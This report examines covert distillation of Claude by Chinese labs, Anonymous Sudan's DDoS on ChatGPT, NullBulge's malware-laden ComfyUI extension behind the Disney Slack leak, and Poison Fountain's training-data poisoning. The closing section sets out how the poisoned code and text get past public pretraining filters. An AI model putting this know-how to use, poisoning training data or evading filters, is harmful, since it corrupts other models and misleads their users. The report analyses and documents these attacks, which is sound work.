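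The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to influence K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable models, apparently Zhipu's failed attempt, and says Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus. The agencies may have seen evidence that Anthropic did not publish. For now, their claims about particular models deserve less trust than the general finding of large covert campaigns, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported from their own services. These three compete with the companies they accuse and share information with each other, so their reports are not fully independent, but each can see traffic that the others cannot.

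### Theft, breach of contract or common practice

Google Threat Intelligence Group calls distillation without permission a form of intellectual property theft, and Google (2026) has called it a type of corporate espionage. Google's terms of service forbid the practice. It harms the companies that build and sell models, but Google acknowledges that it poses little risk to ordinary users, since it doesn't expose their data or interrupt the service.

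"Espionage" is an odd word for reading answers that a company deliberately sends its customers. Those answers can't be trade secrets, because they aren't secret. The reasoning that providers hide is more likely to qualify, particularly when a copier uses trickery to extract it. Using false identities or stolen cards is wrong regardless of what someone does with the answers.

In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert argues that the phrase "distillation attack" conflates a standard training method with the abuse of access. He worries because the phrase has shaped bills in Congress and an executive order that could affect American companies that build on Chinese models. Providers have long banned using a model's answers to build a competitor. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he writes that American academics and makers of open models worried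 about this ban in 2022 and 2023, but that by February 2026 no provider had taken action against any of the smaller ones. Providers apparently tolerated copying until Chinese companies did it commercially and on a large scale.

Critics also accuse the laboratories of hypocrisy. Authors and publishers have long complained that the same companies trained on their work without permission. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions pirated books and scraped articles. It also cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own. The Thinking Machines comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because Moonshot publishes the weights of K2.5 for others to use.

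*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, compares Chinese laboratories' distillation of Western models to Western laboratories' use of human experts. Western laboratories pay suppliers such as Scale AI and Mercor for experts' worked solutions, which the paper treats as distilling from people. Zyphra also trains on other models' answers, so the researcher has a stake in the matter. The comparison leaves out consent, since the experts agreed to the work and got paid for it, whereas Anthropic refused to sell to the Chinese laboratories at all.

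The charge of hypocrisy weakens the laboratories' claim to own what their models have learned, but it does not excuse using stolen payment cards or secretly forwarding customers' requests.

Politics also affects the argument. Anthropic supports American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China and cites distillation as a reason to keep them, since rapid Chinese progress might otherwise suggest that the limits do not work. In an April 2026 White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign actors of using distillation to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees the memo as part of an effort to unite Congress, the White House and the companies behind one agenda. The accusation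 could be true and still serve that purpose.

### How much of a rival's progress distillation explains

Anthropic says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. The three agencies go further and say distillation is the core of those advances. They call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the copied data. Lambert and the Zyphra researcher both think distillation helps but is not decisive.

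In February Lambert estimated how much training data the exchanges contained. If each had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3, an open American model he helped build, had 20 billion. He concluded that the Moonshot and MiniMax data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. He also warned that training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes another model worse, so using them well is itself a research problem.

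The September figures weaken the part of his argument that relied on small numbers. Anthropic counted about 80 times as many exchanges for DeepSeek in two weeks of July as in its whole February report. By Lambert's method, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times the Olmo 3 dataset. Alibaba would have discarded much of that, but this was clearly more than a small experiment.

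His other argument has held up better. Developers now get much of a model's final ability from reinforcement learning, the training on graded attempts that suppliers like Mercor help prepare. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use at this stage. They mainly help beforehand, by getting the model to succeed often enough to learn from it. The copier still has to pay for the computing and build the systems.

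DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 describes a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without starting from examples of reasoning. The Zyphra researcher, who cites this result, notes that the method was less efficient and the model behaved somewhat oddly. The result proves that a model can learn to reason without distillation, but not that DeepSeek or anyone else avoided distillation in the models they sell.

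Claude may also have helped with other parts of reinforcement learning. The Zyphra researcher thinks a lack of varied, reliable practice tasks is a much more common obstacle than getting started. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build practice environments, Zhipu had it write tasks and tests, and DeepSeek used it to grade answers. Lambert doubts that the grading mattered, because DeepSeek had few samples. Help with building the environments could matter more, and it would not show up in a comparison of the two models' answers. But that help is closer to hiring a capable engineer than to copying a model, and software companies everywhere use Claude for similar work.

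Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but it published no figures with that statement. A proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. Only the accused companies can do that, and they have no reason to publish the result. Without that result, the evidence best supports a moderate effect. Distillation saves time and money, especially when a company enters a field where its rivals are far ahead. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark that American laboratories lead by a wide margin.

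Chinese companies also have other ways to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* discusses replicating other laboratories' innovations as one way for developers with less computing power to stay close to the leaders, and a company can do this from published research. China has plenty of experts who could write training examples, but the Zyphra researcher suspects that Chinese laboratories prefer distillation because it is far cheaper and less trouble than managing people.

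Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models' answers would set Chinese labs back temporarily and would hurt independent labs most, since large technology companies have their own data. Yet Anthropic attributes the biggest campaign to Alibaba, one of those large companies. That doesn't prove Alibaba needs the answers, but the company evidently found them worth the expense of thousands of false accounts.

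## Anonymous Sudan and the ChatGPT outage of November 2023

In November 2023 a group called Anonymous Sudan said it had forced ChatGPT offline. This is still the best-documented case of hacktivists disrupting an AI company, because the FBI later obtained records from the group's servers. Hacktivists usually want people to know what they have done, unlike companies that copy a rival's model, which try to pass as ordinary customers. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users at the time, which made it a good target for anyone seeking attention.

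Anonymous Sudan appeared in January 2023. It presented itself as a defender of Sudan and of Muslims worldwide, and took part of its name from Anonymous, an older and looser hacktivist movement. By November it had disrupted Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and OneDrive, among many other targets.

### Two days of outages

OpenAI first reported partial outages of ChatGPT and its API on November 7, according to SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack*. *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI* reports that ChatGPT went down the next day shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern Time and stayed down for about 90 minutes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first blamed high demand after the company announced new features earlier that week. Late on November 8, OpenAI instead attributed the disruption to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack" but did not name an attacker.

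Both explanations may be partly right. A service that is already busy has less spare capacity, so a smaller flood of traffic can stop it. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, uses the name LameDuck for Anonymous Sudan. Its *Inside LameDuck* (2024) reports that the group timed some attacks for its targets' busiest periods.

On November 8 the group claimed responsibility on Telegram and gave four reasons, which The CyberWire's *Anonymous Sudan claims attacks on ChatGPT and Cloudflare* (2023) reprinted. It objected to OpenAI's links with Israel, including Altman's meetings with Israeli officials and his interest in investing there. It also objected to the use of AI in weapons and by intelligence agencies such as Mossad. It said it was attacking any American company, including OpenAI, and it accused ChatGPT of a general bias towards Israel and against Palestinians.

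Elliott Peterson wrote in *Affidavit*, the sworn statement the FBI used to apply for an arrest warrant, that the group threatened persistent attacks unless OpenAI changed the chatbot's behaviour and dismissed its head of research.

A DDoS attack blocks a service from outside without giving the attackers access to the victim's systems, so Anonymous Sudan could not read users' conversations, copy the model's weights or alter ChatGPT's answers. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment alleges that the group disrupted ChatGPT but does not allege that it took anything from OpenAI. No estimate of OpenAI's losses is public.

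### How a flood of requests stops a chatbot

Most DDoS attackers use a botnet, a network of hacked devices. Anonymous Sudan also called its tool a botnet, but according to Cloudflare, it used rented cloud servers instead. A control server sent orders to these servers, which passed the attack traffic through open proxies, machines belonging to uninvolved third parties that forward traffic for almost anyone. The victim saw only the proxies, so a company in OpenAI's position can recognise an attack from its traffic without being able to tell who sent it.

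Anonymous Sudan mostly used "layer 7" DDoS attacks, which keep a website's software busy answering requests that look like those of real visitors, whereas cruder attacks fill the victim's internet connection with junk. The group sometimes targeted pages or functions that need a lot of processing for each request. It also kept the rate of requests relatively low so that they blended in with legitimate traffic.

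Almost every request to a chatbot needs a lot of processing. A news site can prepare a page once and send the saved copy to every visitor, a defence Cloudflare recommends. Saved copies do little for a chatbot, because people type different prompts and the model has to compute each answer token by token on expensive processors.

Suppose one machine can send 5,000 saved web pages a second but write only 20 chatbot answers. An attacker who sends 1,000 requests a second would occupy a fifth of one machine at a news site and 50 machines at a chatbot company. At half a cent per thousand tokens, RAND's upper figure for running a frontier model in 2024, answers of 500 tokens each would cost the chatbot company about $9,000 an hour. In an attack meant to cause an outage, though, the lost capacity matters more, because customers can't use those 50 machines and the company can't easily find 50 more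 at an hour's notice.

Providers can protect the model by first running checks that take little computation, such as confirming that a request comes from a valid account with allowance remaining. The attacker may then flood the login system instead. Strict limits also turn away real users, especially just after a launch, and keeping spare processors idle is expensive. OpenAI has not said publicly which part of its service the traffic overloaded, so the flood of November 2023 may not have reached the models.

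### The theory that Russia was behind it

At the time, much of the security industry believed Anonymous Sudan was Russian. SecurityWeek wrote that the group did not appear to have any ties to Sudan, and The CyberWire called it a "Kremlin front".

There were reasons to think that Anonymous Sudan worked for Russia. The group worked with the pro-Russian hacktivist group Killnet, posted some messages in Russian, and attacked targets in Ukraine and the Baltic states. Analysts at the security firm Netscout, quoted by Insurance Journal, found that it often overlooked actions against Sudan or Islam in non-Western countries. Some researchers also thought that grassroots activists could not afford to rent so many servers. In June 2023, a spokesperson had denied that the group worked for Russia, arguing that the countries hostile to Islam were also hostile to Russia.

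The FBI got its evidence from inside the operation. A cooperating witness bought access to the attack tool for $600 in bitcoin from a seller who used the name WilfordCEO. Peterson tested the tool and later found his test attacks in its records, which showed that the records were accurate. Many attacks launched from the administrator's account matched attacks the group had claimed on Telegram.

PayPal, another victim, had identified accounts on its platform that probably belonged to members of Anonymous Sudan. Records linked to those accounts led Peterson to email accounts used by Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer, a young Sudanese man.

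Peterson interviewed Omer and a sibling on March 20, 2024. During the sibling's interview, the group announced that an attack on the United Arab Emirates had begun. Peterson asked the sibling to phone Omer, and the sibling then said Omer had stopped the attack. The announcement disappeared from Telegram. According to Peterson, Omer later admitted that he was WilfordCEO and that he helped run both the tool and the group.

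The argument about money also failed. The group got its servers by defrauding cloud companies, often moving to new accounts before a billing cycle ended, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2024). Akamai's *Démantèlement d'Anonymous Sudan* confirms the fraud and adds that some of the servers came from Akamai's own hosting business, which shut down thousands of them.

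Cloudflare still thinks the charges don't rule out some Russian involvement, because of the group's allies, targets and messages. But investigators told the Post they had found no evidence that officials in Russia, Sudan or anywhere else took part, and prosecutors saw no sign of outside money. The Justice Department has been willing to accuse Russia in a separate case in the same Los Angeles district, where it charged a Ukrainian woman over her alleged work with two hacking groups that it calls Russian state-sponsored. Anonymous Sudan probably cooperated with pro-Russian hacktivists because they shared enemies, and there is no public evidence that Moscow gave it orders.

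### Protest, advertising and extortion

Even without the Russian theory, the motives are mixed. Martin Estrada, then the US attorney in Los Angeles, told the Post that Sudanese nationalism drove most of the attacks, "with financial sprinkled in". Krebs on Security (2024), summarising the FBI's complaint, describes the best-known attacks as, in effect, advertisements for a rental service.

Anonymous Sudan rented out its attack tool. Krebs on Security reports prices of $150 a day, for up to 100 attacks, and $700 a week. The Record's *Sudanese brothers charged for ‘Anonymous Sudan’ attacks targeting critical infrastructure, government agencies* (2024) cites Amazon researchers who found lower prices. Peterson counted more than 100 users of the tool, including the administrators. Akamai says the group had been selling DDoS attacks for at least a year before it took up political causes. Even if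 Akamai is right, the group's politics may have been sincere.

The group also tried extortion. In June 2023 it asked Microsoft for $1 million to stop an attack and explain how to prevent another. Cloudflare lists a $30,000 demand to a fan-fiction site and a demand to Scandinavian Airlines that grew from $3,500 to $3 million.

The group's known demands on OpenAI did not include money, and its complaint about ChatGPT's answers was specific to the company. Both facts fit a political motive, but the choice of targets looks less political. According to the indictment, the group attacked CNN, the Washington Post, the Associated Press, Yahoo, PayPal, Target, OpenAI and Cloudflare between October 27 and November 9, 2023. Several of these have little to do with Israel and nothing to do with AI. Cloudflare sells protection against DDoS attacks, and the others are all famous. A group that wanted to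 stop military uses of AI would have had better targets than a public chatbot.

Anonymous Sudan also cared a lot about getting credit. In one Telegram post, it promised to make OpenAI admit it was under a DDoS attack, as the group said it had done with Microsoft. An admission would have drawn attention to a protest, but it would also have proved to customers that the group's attack tool worked. Many of the group's posts named the tool, and some ended with contact details for buyers. The group probably did dislike OpenAI, and chose it because an attack on it would be widely noticed.

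### The charges against the Omer brothers

An indictment unsealed on October 16, 2024, charges Ahmed Omer, then 22, and his brother Alaa, 27, with conspiring to damage protected computers. Ahmed faces three further counts of damaging them. Alaa allegedly wrote code but did not direct attacks. The indictment also mentions three uncharged members.

Flashpoint's *Two Sudanese Nationals Indicted for Alleged Role in Anonymous Sudan Cyberattacks* (2024) reproduces the Justice Department's figures. In about one year, the group and its paying customers used its tool for more than 35,000 DDoS attacks, causing more than $10 million in damage to American victims. On its Telegram channels, the group claimed only hundreds of attacks, so most of the 35,000 probably had no declared cause.

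The most serious allegation is that an attack on Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles in February 2024 forced it to send emergency patients elsewhere for about eight hours. The group called the attack revenge for the bombing of hospitals in Gaza. Ahmed Omer could be sentenced to life in prison because of it, and his brother faces up to five years. Estrada said a guilty verdict would be the first cybercrime conviction in the United States tied to physical harm, according to CBS News.

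The brothers were arrested abroad in March 2024. US authorities seized the tool's servers and source code that month, which stopped attacks from that network. Estrada declined to name the country holding them or to say whether the United States would seek their extradition. No extradition, plea or trial was publicly known by early December 2026, so the charges remain allegations.

### Hacktivist attacks on AI companies since 2023

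The indictment describes one other attack on an AI service. On January 6, 2024, the group allegedly flooded the programming interface of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The indictment doesn't mention a stated reason or how long any disruption lasted.

There appears to be no public evidence, beyond attackers' own claims, that a politically motivated attack took down an AI company, an AI data centre or a government AI system in 2025 or 2026. Some attacks may have gone unreported, since companies seldom explain outages in detail and the public wouldn't notice a blocked attack.

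DDoS attacks are easy to rent. Verdict's *AI‑enhanced DDoS‑for‑hire operations increased rapidly in 2025* reports that Netscout counted about 7.5 million DDoS attacks worldwide in the second half of 2025. Some rental services now have a chatbot that picks the method and launches the attack for the customer. Netscout also saw more hacktivist activity, with a wider range of motives, but its list of the hardest-hit sectors includes government, finance and telecommunications, not AI companies. Police keep closing the rental services. The Justice Department says prosecutors in Anchorage and Los Angeles have charged more than 11 people over four years, and authorities have seized more than 100 web domains.

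### Checking a claim of responsibility

Hacktivists can easily claim responsibility for outages they did not cause. Anonymous Sudan usually offered links to reports from Check Host, a website that tests whether a service is responding. These reports show when a site was unreachable, but not why. On March 5, 2024, the group posted a screenshot showing that Facebook was down, among claims about its own attacks. Peterson heard through a third party that Facebook's trouble was internal.

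Chatbots also fail without any attacker. El Balad's *على رأسها ChatGPT وجروك .. عطل مفاجئ يضرب منصات الذكاء الاصطناعي الشهيرة*, an Egyptian news report, describes a more recent outage that hit ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the coding tool Cursor at about the same time. Users filed more than 6,300 complaints about Claude and nearly 2,800 about ChatGPT on the outage-tracking site Downdetector. Unrelated services such as the accounting program QuickBooks had problems too. The Greek outlet To Thema Online's *Αποκαταστάθηκαν σε μεγάλο βαθμό τα προβλήματα σε ChatGPT, Claude, Grok και Gemini* reports that people suspected shared cloud services or internet routing, but nobody had confirmed a cause. Any group could have claimed responsibility for that outage and posted genuine screenshots of it.

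Several companies failing together therefore suggests a shared supplier but doesn't prove it. Claude also had trouble on November 8, 2023. The cause was never made public, and the indictment's list of attacks on American companies does not include one on Anthropic. The two failures may have happened together by chance.

A claim of responsibility is more convincing if it contains something an onlooker could not know. A warning posted before the outage is stronger evidence than a boast posted afterwards, and so is an attack that starts and stops when the group says it will. The victim can then check whether its traffic looked like an attack at those times. The attacker's own server logs are better still, but usually only police can get them.

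Within a day or so of the ChatGPT outage, Anonymous Sudan had claimed responsibility and OpenAI had publicly described the traffic. OpenAI's description made the claim plausible, though another attacker could have sent the traffic. Eleven months later, prosecutors alleged in an indictment that the traffic had come through Anonymous Sudan's server.

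## NullBulge and the Disney leak

In July 2024 NullBulge, a self-declared hacktivist group, published about 1.1 terabytes of internal messages and files from the Walt Disney Company and said it was defending artists against AI. The group claimed to be Russian but was actually one man, Ryan Mitchell Kramer of Santa Clarita, California, who later pleaded guilty. He got access to Disney through an employee who had installed a free AI image tool on his home computer.

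### The false ComfyUI extension

Stable Diffusion is an image generator that people can run on their own computers. Many use it through ComfyUI, a free graphical interface, and add features with extensions that strangers share on GitHub. One extension, ComfyUI_LLMVISION, let users work with GPT-4 and Claude 3 inside ComfyUI, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub*.

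An extension usually lists other packages for the computer to install, and the list in ComfyUI_LLMVISION led to altered copies of OpenAI's and Anthropic's packages. According to vpnMentor's *ComfyUI Users Targeted by Malicious Custom Node* (2024), the code collected browser passwords, card details and browsing history and sent them to a Discord server. It could also steal cryptocurrency wallets, take screenshots and copy files that contained certain keywords. A Reddit user found the code after a wave of unauthorised attempts to log in to their accounts.

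NullBulge took credit on the extension's GitHub page and claimed to have hijacked the account of its real author, known as AppleBotzz. The security firm SentinelOne doubted this because the project had never contained harmless code. In its July 2024 report, *NullBulge*, the firm said it was more likely that NullBulge had controlled AppleBotzz all along, but it lacked the evidence to confirm this. Kramer later admitted that he had posted a malicious AI art program himself, which supports the firm's suspicion.

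The same researchers found similar code in two tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and AI software. NullBulge also hid malware in add-ons for BeamNG, a driving game. These add-ons let the attacker control a player's computer remotely and then install ransomware built with a leaked kit from the LockBit gang.

### Why users of hobbyist AI tools were easy to reach

NullBulge only had to publish something that hobbyists wanted and wait for them to install it, whereas TeamPCP had to break into established software projects before it could poison their packages. People who experiment with image generators routinely install strangers' code to get new features, and an unknown author on GitHub doesn't look suspicious to them.

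Reading the extension's own code would not have exposed the theft, because the malicious code was in packages with the names of real ones. vpnMentor's researchers thought that even experienced users would have trouble detecting it. Hobbyists also have no security staff to check their downloads. The Disney employee's antivirus program missed the malware on his computer, although a second one found it almost immediately.

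A home computer often holds a family's passwords and bank details, and sometimes a login to an employer's systems. People who connect GPT-4 or Claude to an image program are also likely to keep API keys there. The employee's sister told the Los Angeles Post that he had downloaded the tool to have fun with his children (Jamal, 2024, *Siblings of Disney Engineer Named in Alleged Hack Defend His Innocence*).

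Other criminals have used the same kind of bait. 404 Media's *A Network of AI ‘Nudify’ Sites Are a Front* describes websites that promised to undress people in photographs but infected visitors with password-stealing malware. Researchers attributed the sites to Fin7, a Russian crime group. Victims have a reason not to report the infection, because they would have to admit visiting such a site.

### From a home computer to Disney's Slack

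The employee was Matthew Van Andel, a software engineer who later told his story to the press. The Wall Street Journal's *A Disney Worker Downloaded an AI Tool* (2025) reports that the program he installed did make images, so he had no reason to suspect it. The program also gave the attacker access to 1Password, the password manager where he kept hundreds of logins, and to the session cookies that kept him logged in.

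Many of his accounts required a second login code, but 1Password supplied those codes too. 1Password itself needed only a username and password, because he had not set it to require a second code. The attacker could therefore get into accounts that would have blocked someone with only his passwords.

Kramer used these logins to reach Disney's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*, he downloaded data from thousands of non-public channels in May 2024. The leak contained more than 44 million messages and averaged about 25 kilobytes per message. That is far more than a typed message takes up, so most of the volume must have been attached files.

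If the download took the whole month, it averaged about 35 gigabytes a day through one employee's account. A company that monitors how much data each account reads should notice that. Limiting each employee to the channels they need would also have reduced the loss.

Accounts differ on which program Van Andel installed and when. Prosecutors describe it only as a supposed AI art program and say he downloaded it in April or May 2024, while The Wall Street Journal says February. 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* identifies it as the ComfyUI extension. PC Gamer's *A furry hacktivist group has breached Disney, leaked 1.1TiB of data* had earlier attributed the breach to a BeamNG add-on. The evidence for an AI tool is much stronger, since the plea agreement and Van Andel's family both describe one, but the published court material doesn't confirm that it was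 ComfyUI_LLMVISION.

### The threat and the publication

On July 11, 2024, Van Andel saw a Discord message from a stranger who knew what he had told colleagues on Slack about lunch a few days earlier. He called Disney's security team, which confirmed that someone had broken into his Slack account. While he was on the phone, someone emailed him to complain that he had marked an earlier message as spam. "Respond, do what we want, or end up on the net," the sender wrote.

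Kramer published the Slack files the next day, along with Van Andel's medical, bank and personal information. The material included every login stored in his 1Password account, his Social Security number and access details for his home cameras. Strangers then took over his children's accounts on the gaming platform Roblox and posted offensive messages from his social media accounts.

The published accounts of the threats don't specify what Kramer wanted Van Andel to do. Kramer also left him very little time to do it, because NullBulge had been releasing Disney artwork since the end of June and was already running a public countdown on July 11. Kramer may have planned to publish regardless of Van Andel's answer, in which case the threats were meant to frighten him or to get something else from him first.

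### Protest, money or attention

NullBulge's website listed three "sins" that made a company a target: promoting cryptocurrency, publishing AI-generated artwork, and stealing from artists or the platforms that support them. NullBulge also claimed not to be after money, according to ITPro's *What's really motivating the Disney hackers?*. In emails to journalists, it said it had chosen Disney because of the company's contracts with artists, approach to AI and treatment of consumers. The post announcing the leak also mentioned Disney's 2017 closure of Club Penguin, a children's online game, which may have been another reason or a joke.

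SentinelOne found that the same persona had used its own malware to steal logins and sold them on a criminal forum. It had also sold stolen OpenAI API keys there and through an online shop. Eric Parker, a security researcher who had followed NullBulge, told The Wall Street Journal he thought the group was one young man who wanted attention rather than money.

| Possible motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
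|---|---|---|
| Protest against AI art | The published mission; extensions aimed at people who make AI images | Sales of OpenAI keys; attacks on players of a driving game; threats to an individual |
| Money | Sales of stolen logins and keys; ransomware; theft of card details | No known ransom demand to Disney; Disney's data given away free |
| Attention | Countdown to the leak; emails to several news organisations | Doesn't explain the card theft or the quiet sale of keys |

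The sales are the strongest evidence against NullBulge's declared cause, because they helped other people use generative AI. However, prosecutors did not include them in the conduct they said Kramer admitted. Linking them to him depends on both SentinelOne's finding that the sellers' accounts belonged to NullBulge and his guilty plea, which connects him to that name. SentinelOne published images of the sales listings.

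He could have had more than one motive. Someone who hates AI art might think its users deserve to lose their passwords, and NullBulge advertised "payback through honeypots and malicious mods" as one of its services. The same person could also sell what he stole and enjoy the publicity.

Even if Kramer sincerely believed in the cause, that would explain little of what he did. He posted the bait publicly and compromised whoever installed it, so he did not single out Disney at the start. Vigliarolo concluded in The Register that Kramer didn't seem to have been targeting the company. Van Andel's sister said the attackers first stole card and banking data and only later realised where Van Andel worked. The cause did not require publishing the medical records of Van Andel, an engineer with no evident say in how Disney used AI.

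Opposition to AI art explains the publication better than it explains the theft, since giving the files away embarrassed Disney and earned nothing directly. A wish for attention explains the publication equally well. The evidence best supports the view that the hacker stole for money, found something far more newsworthy than card numbers, and presented the leak as a protest. The public record doesn't show whether he also disliked AI art.

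### The plea and the sentence

Prosecutors announced on May 1, 2025, that Kramer, then 25, had agreed to plead guilty to accessing a computer to obtain information and threatening to damage a protected computer, both felonies. He admitted that at least two other people had installed his program and that he had broken into their computers and accounts as well. Prosecutors called NullBulge a "fake Russia-based hacktivist group" but did not say why he had invented it.

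The FBI investigated the case, and a Disney spokesperson told the Miami Herald's parent company that Disney had worked closely with law enforcement. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how investigators traced him.

Each charge carried up to five years in prison. A federal judge sentenced him to one year and three months, according to Hoodline's *Santa Clarita Man Sentenced For Disney Slack Hack* (2026) and MyNewsLA. Hoodline gives the date as May 15, 2026. The plea shows who took the Disney files and how, which is more than investigators can establish in most hacktivist cases. It does not show his motive, because neither charge depended on his views on artists.

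### How the group's own account became the news

Governments also hide behind invented activist groups. Check Point Research's *Modern Approach to Attributing Hacktivist Groups* describes fake grassroots groups that let the people behind an attack deny involvement, and looks for links between groups by comparing the language of thousands of their messages. Kramer invented a group too, but without a government behind him. A supposedly Russian group would have seemed beyond the reach of American police, and its cause gave journalists something to write about besides stolen passwords.

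For the first few days NullBulge was almost the only source on the leak, as Disney said only that it was investigating. KSL's *Hacker group claims it leaked internal Disney Slack messages over AI concerns*, a reprinted CNN story, attributes the claims to the group and says that CNN could not verify them. But it relies mainly on the group's emails for its account of the attacker. In them, NullBulge said that it was a Russian organisation, that it had chosen its target on principle and that a Disney employee knew about the intrusion.

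An early article, CPO Magazine's *Hacktivists Claim Disney Data Leak Was Protest Against AI Art*, quotes Kevin Reed, the security chief of the software company Acronis, who concluded from NullBulge's blog that the attacker had compromised one employee's computer. In the same article, the security specialist Ilia Kolochenko called NullBulge's professed cause a smokescreen. He was probably right about that, but he also thought hacktivists were unlikely to run an operation on such a scale, and he told ITPro that it suggested a larger organisation. The size of the theft was weak evidence for this, because one stolen login had opened thousands of channels.

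Corrections spread slowly. SentinelOne published its evidence of the sales in July 2024. In September, *Disney says most of its business will stop using Slack* (Lake, 2024) still opened by attributing the leak to the group's dislike of Disney's AI art, although it quoted Kolochenko's doubts further down. By the time of the plea, reporters had largely dropped the story of Russian activists. SecurityWeek's *Man Admits Hacking Disney and Leaking Data Disguised as Hacktivist* contrasts the group's mission with SentinelOne's findings.

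NullBulge's claim that Van Andel was its "inside man" did the most direct harm. The group said it had published his details because he got cold feet and cut off its access. According to The Wall Street Journal, he learned of the intrusion only from the Discord message. Kramer's plea describes him as a victim who downloaded a malicious file and does not mention any cooperation. Two months after the leak, his siblings were still answering the accusation in the press, and no public evidence could yet clear him.

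### What happened to the employee and to Disney

Disney dismissed Van Andel 11 days after the first message. The company said an examination of his work laptop had found misconduct, which he denies. It did not cite the download as a reason. He lost his health insurance and about $200,000 in bonuses, and had panic attacks.

In December 2024 his lawyer demanded an eight-figure settlement from Disney for lost wages and emotional distress. By the end of February 2025 he had sued in a California state court, claiming the company had made him a scapegoat, according to Legal Tech News' *'David and Goliath'?* (2025). No outcome of the suit appears to be public.

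The leaked files also contained customers' private information and employees' passport numbers. *Hacker Pleads Guilty in 1.1TB Disney Data Breach Case from 2024*, an article on the Disney news site WDWNT, mentions a class action filed against the company in October 2024. Disney told investors it did not expect the incident to materially affect its finances.

Disney also decided to stop using Slack, which said there was no evidence of a flaw in its service. Switching services would have done little against this attack, since a thief with an employee's passwords and session cookies could probably have entered the replacement too. Van Andel reset his hundreds of logins in the days after the threat, but in early 2025 he was still seeing signs of people trying the published logins on his accounts.

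## Activists who poison training data

Ryan Kramer needed malware and a stolen login to reach Disney's files, but activists who poison training data don't have to break into anything. AI companies train models on web pages copied by automated programs called crawlers, and anyone who runs a website can put false material where a crawler will find it.

Crawlers download a lot of text. *Feeding the Crawlers*, a 2026 presentation to an internet engineering meeting, describes a website for a fictional company. Its creators filled it with practically endless text and did not limit or block any bots. In five months the site served a billion requests, about 75 a second, and five bots made more than three-quarters of them.

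### What Poison Fountain is

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty computer code and text for crawlers to collect. Futurism, a technology news site, reported in January 2026 that the project asks website owners to hide links to this material in their pages. A member told The Register that the code contains logic errors.

The people behind it are anonymous. They say they work in the AI industry, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. On their website, they say they want to damage AI systems because they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who now warns about the technology, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. Their goal is therefore to weaken AI in general, not to get paid for copied work or to keep one website's content out of a model.

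*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed the project through the first half of the year. Its developer opened a Reddit community in February, announced 11 new versions of the generator by June, and wrote more than half of the community's posts. That looks more like one or a few busy people with an audience than a large movement. About 40 percent of the discussions included claims that the poison works, and 16 percent included doubts.

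The researchers collected 2,000 samples of Poison Fountain's output in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand for invented functions, misused functions, false facts and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 68 percent, so almost a third of the supposed poison was harmless as far as they could tell. One defective sample was a baseball report about the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. A model trained on that report would learn some false information about baseball, but also correct English.

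The project's supporters hoped to serve a terabyte of this material a day by the end of 2026. Getting someone to keep that much text is much harder than generating it. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers train on, and found 14 Poison Fountain documents in its crawls from January to June. All 14 came from the project developer's own service. The archive had no record of the one independent site they checked.

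Fourteen is a minimum, because AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what they take. But it is the only figure outsiders have been able to check.

### What filters remove

Before training, developers run the data they collect through a series of filters that remove duplicates, spam, unwanted languages and text that looks badly written. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt three public filtering systems for web text and tested them on Poison Fountain and on ordinary material. The table shows the share of documents that passed the filters.

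| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Two of the filtering systems kept the poison more often than ordinary web pages, partly because most of the ordinary pages were not in English. When the filters did remove the poison, they did so because its format resembles a technical manual. FineWeb removed real manuals at an even higher rate. None of the systems removed a document because its content was false.

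Poison Fountain's code got through more easily. The filters used for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, kept 93.6 percent of it, compared with 95 percent of ordinary GitHub code. But StarCoder2's developers take their code from public repositories, so the poison would reach such a dataset only if someone uploaded it to one of them.

The study tested public filters, and the leading companies may have better ones. A company can also check things that no filter in the study checked, such as whether a function exists or whether a program does what its description says. These checks take more work than checking format. Computers can do much of that work for code, but false statements about the world are harder to catch.

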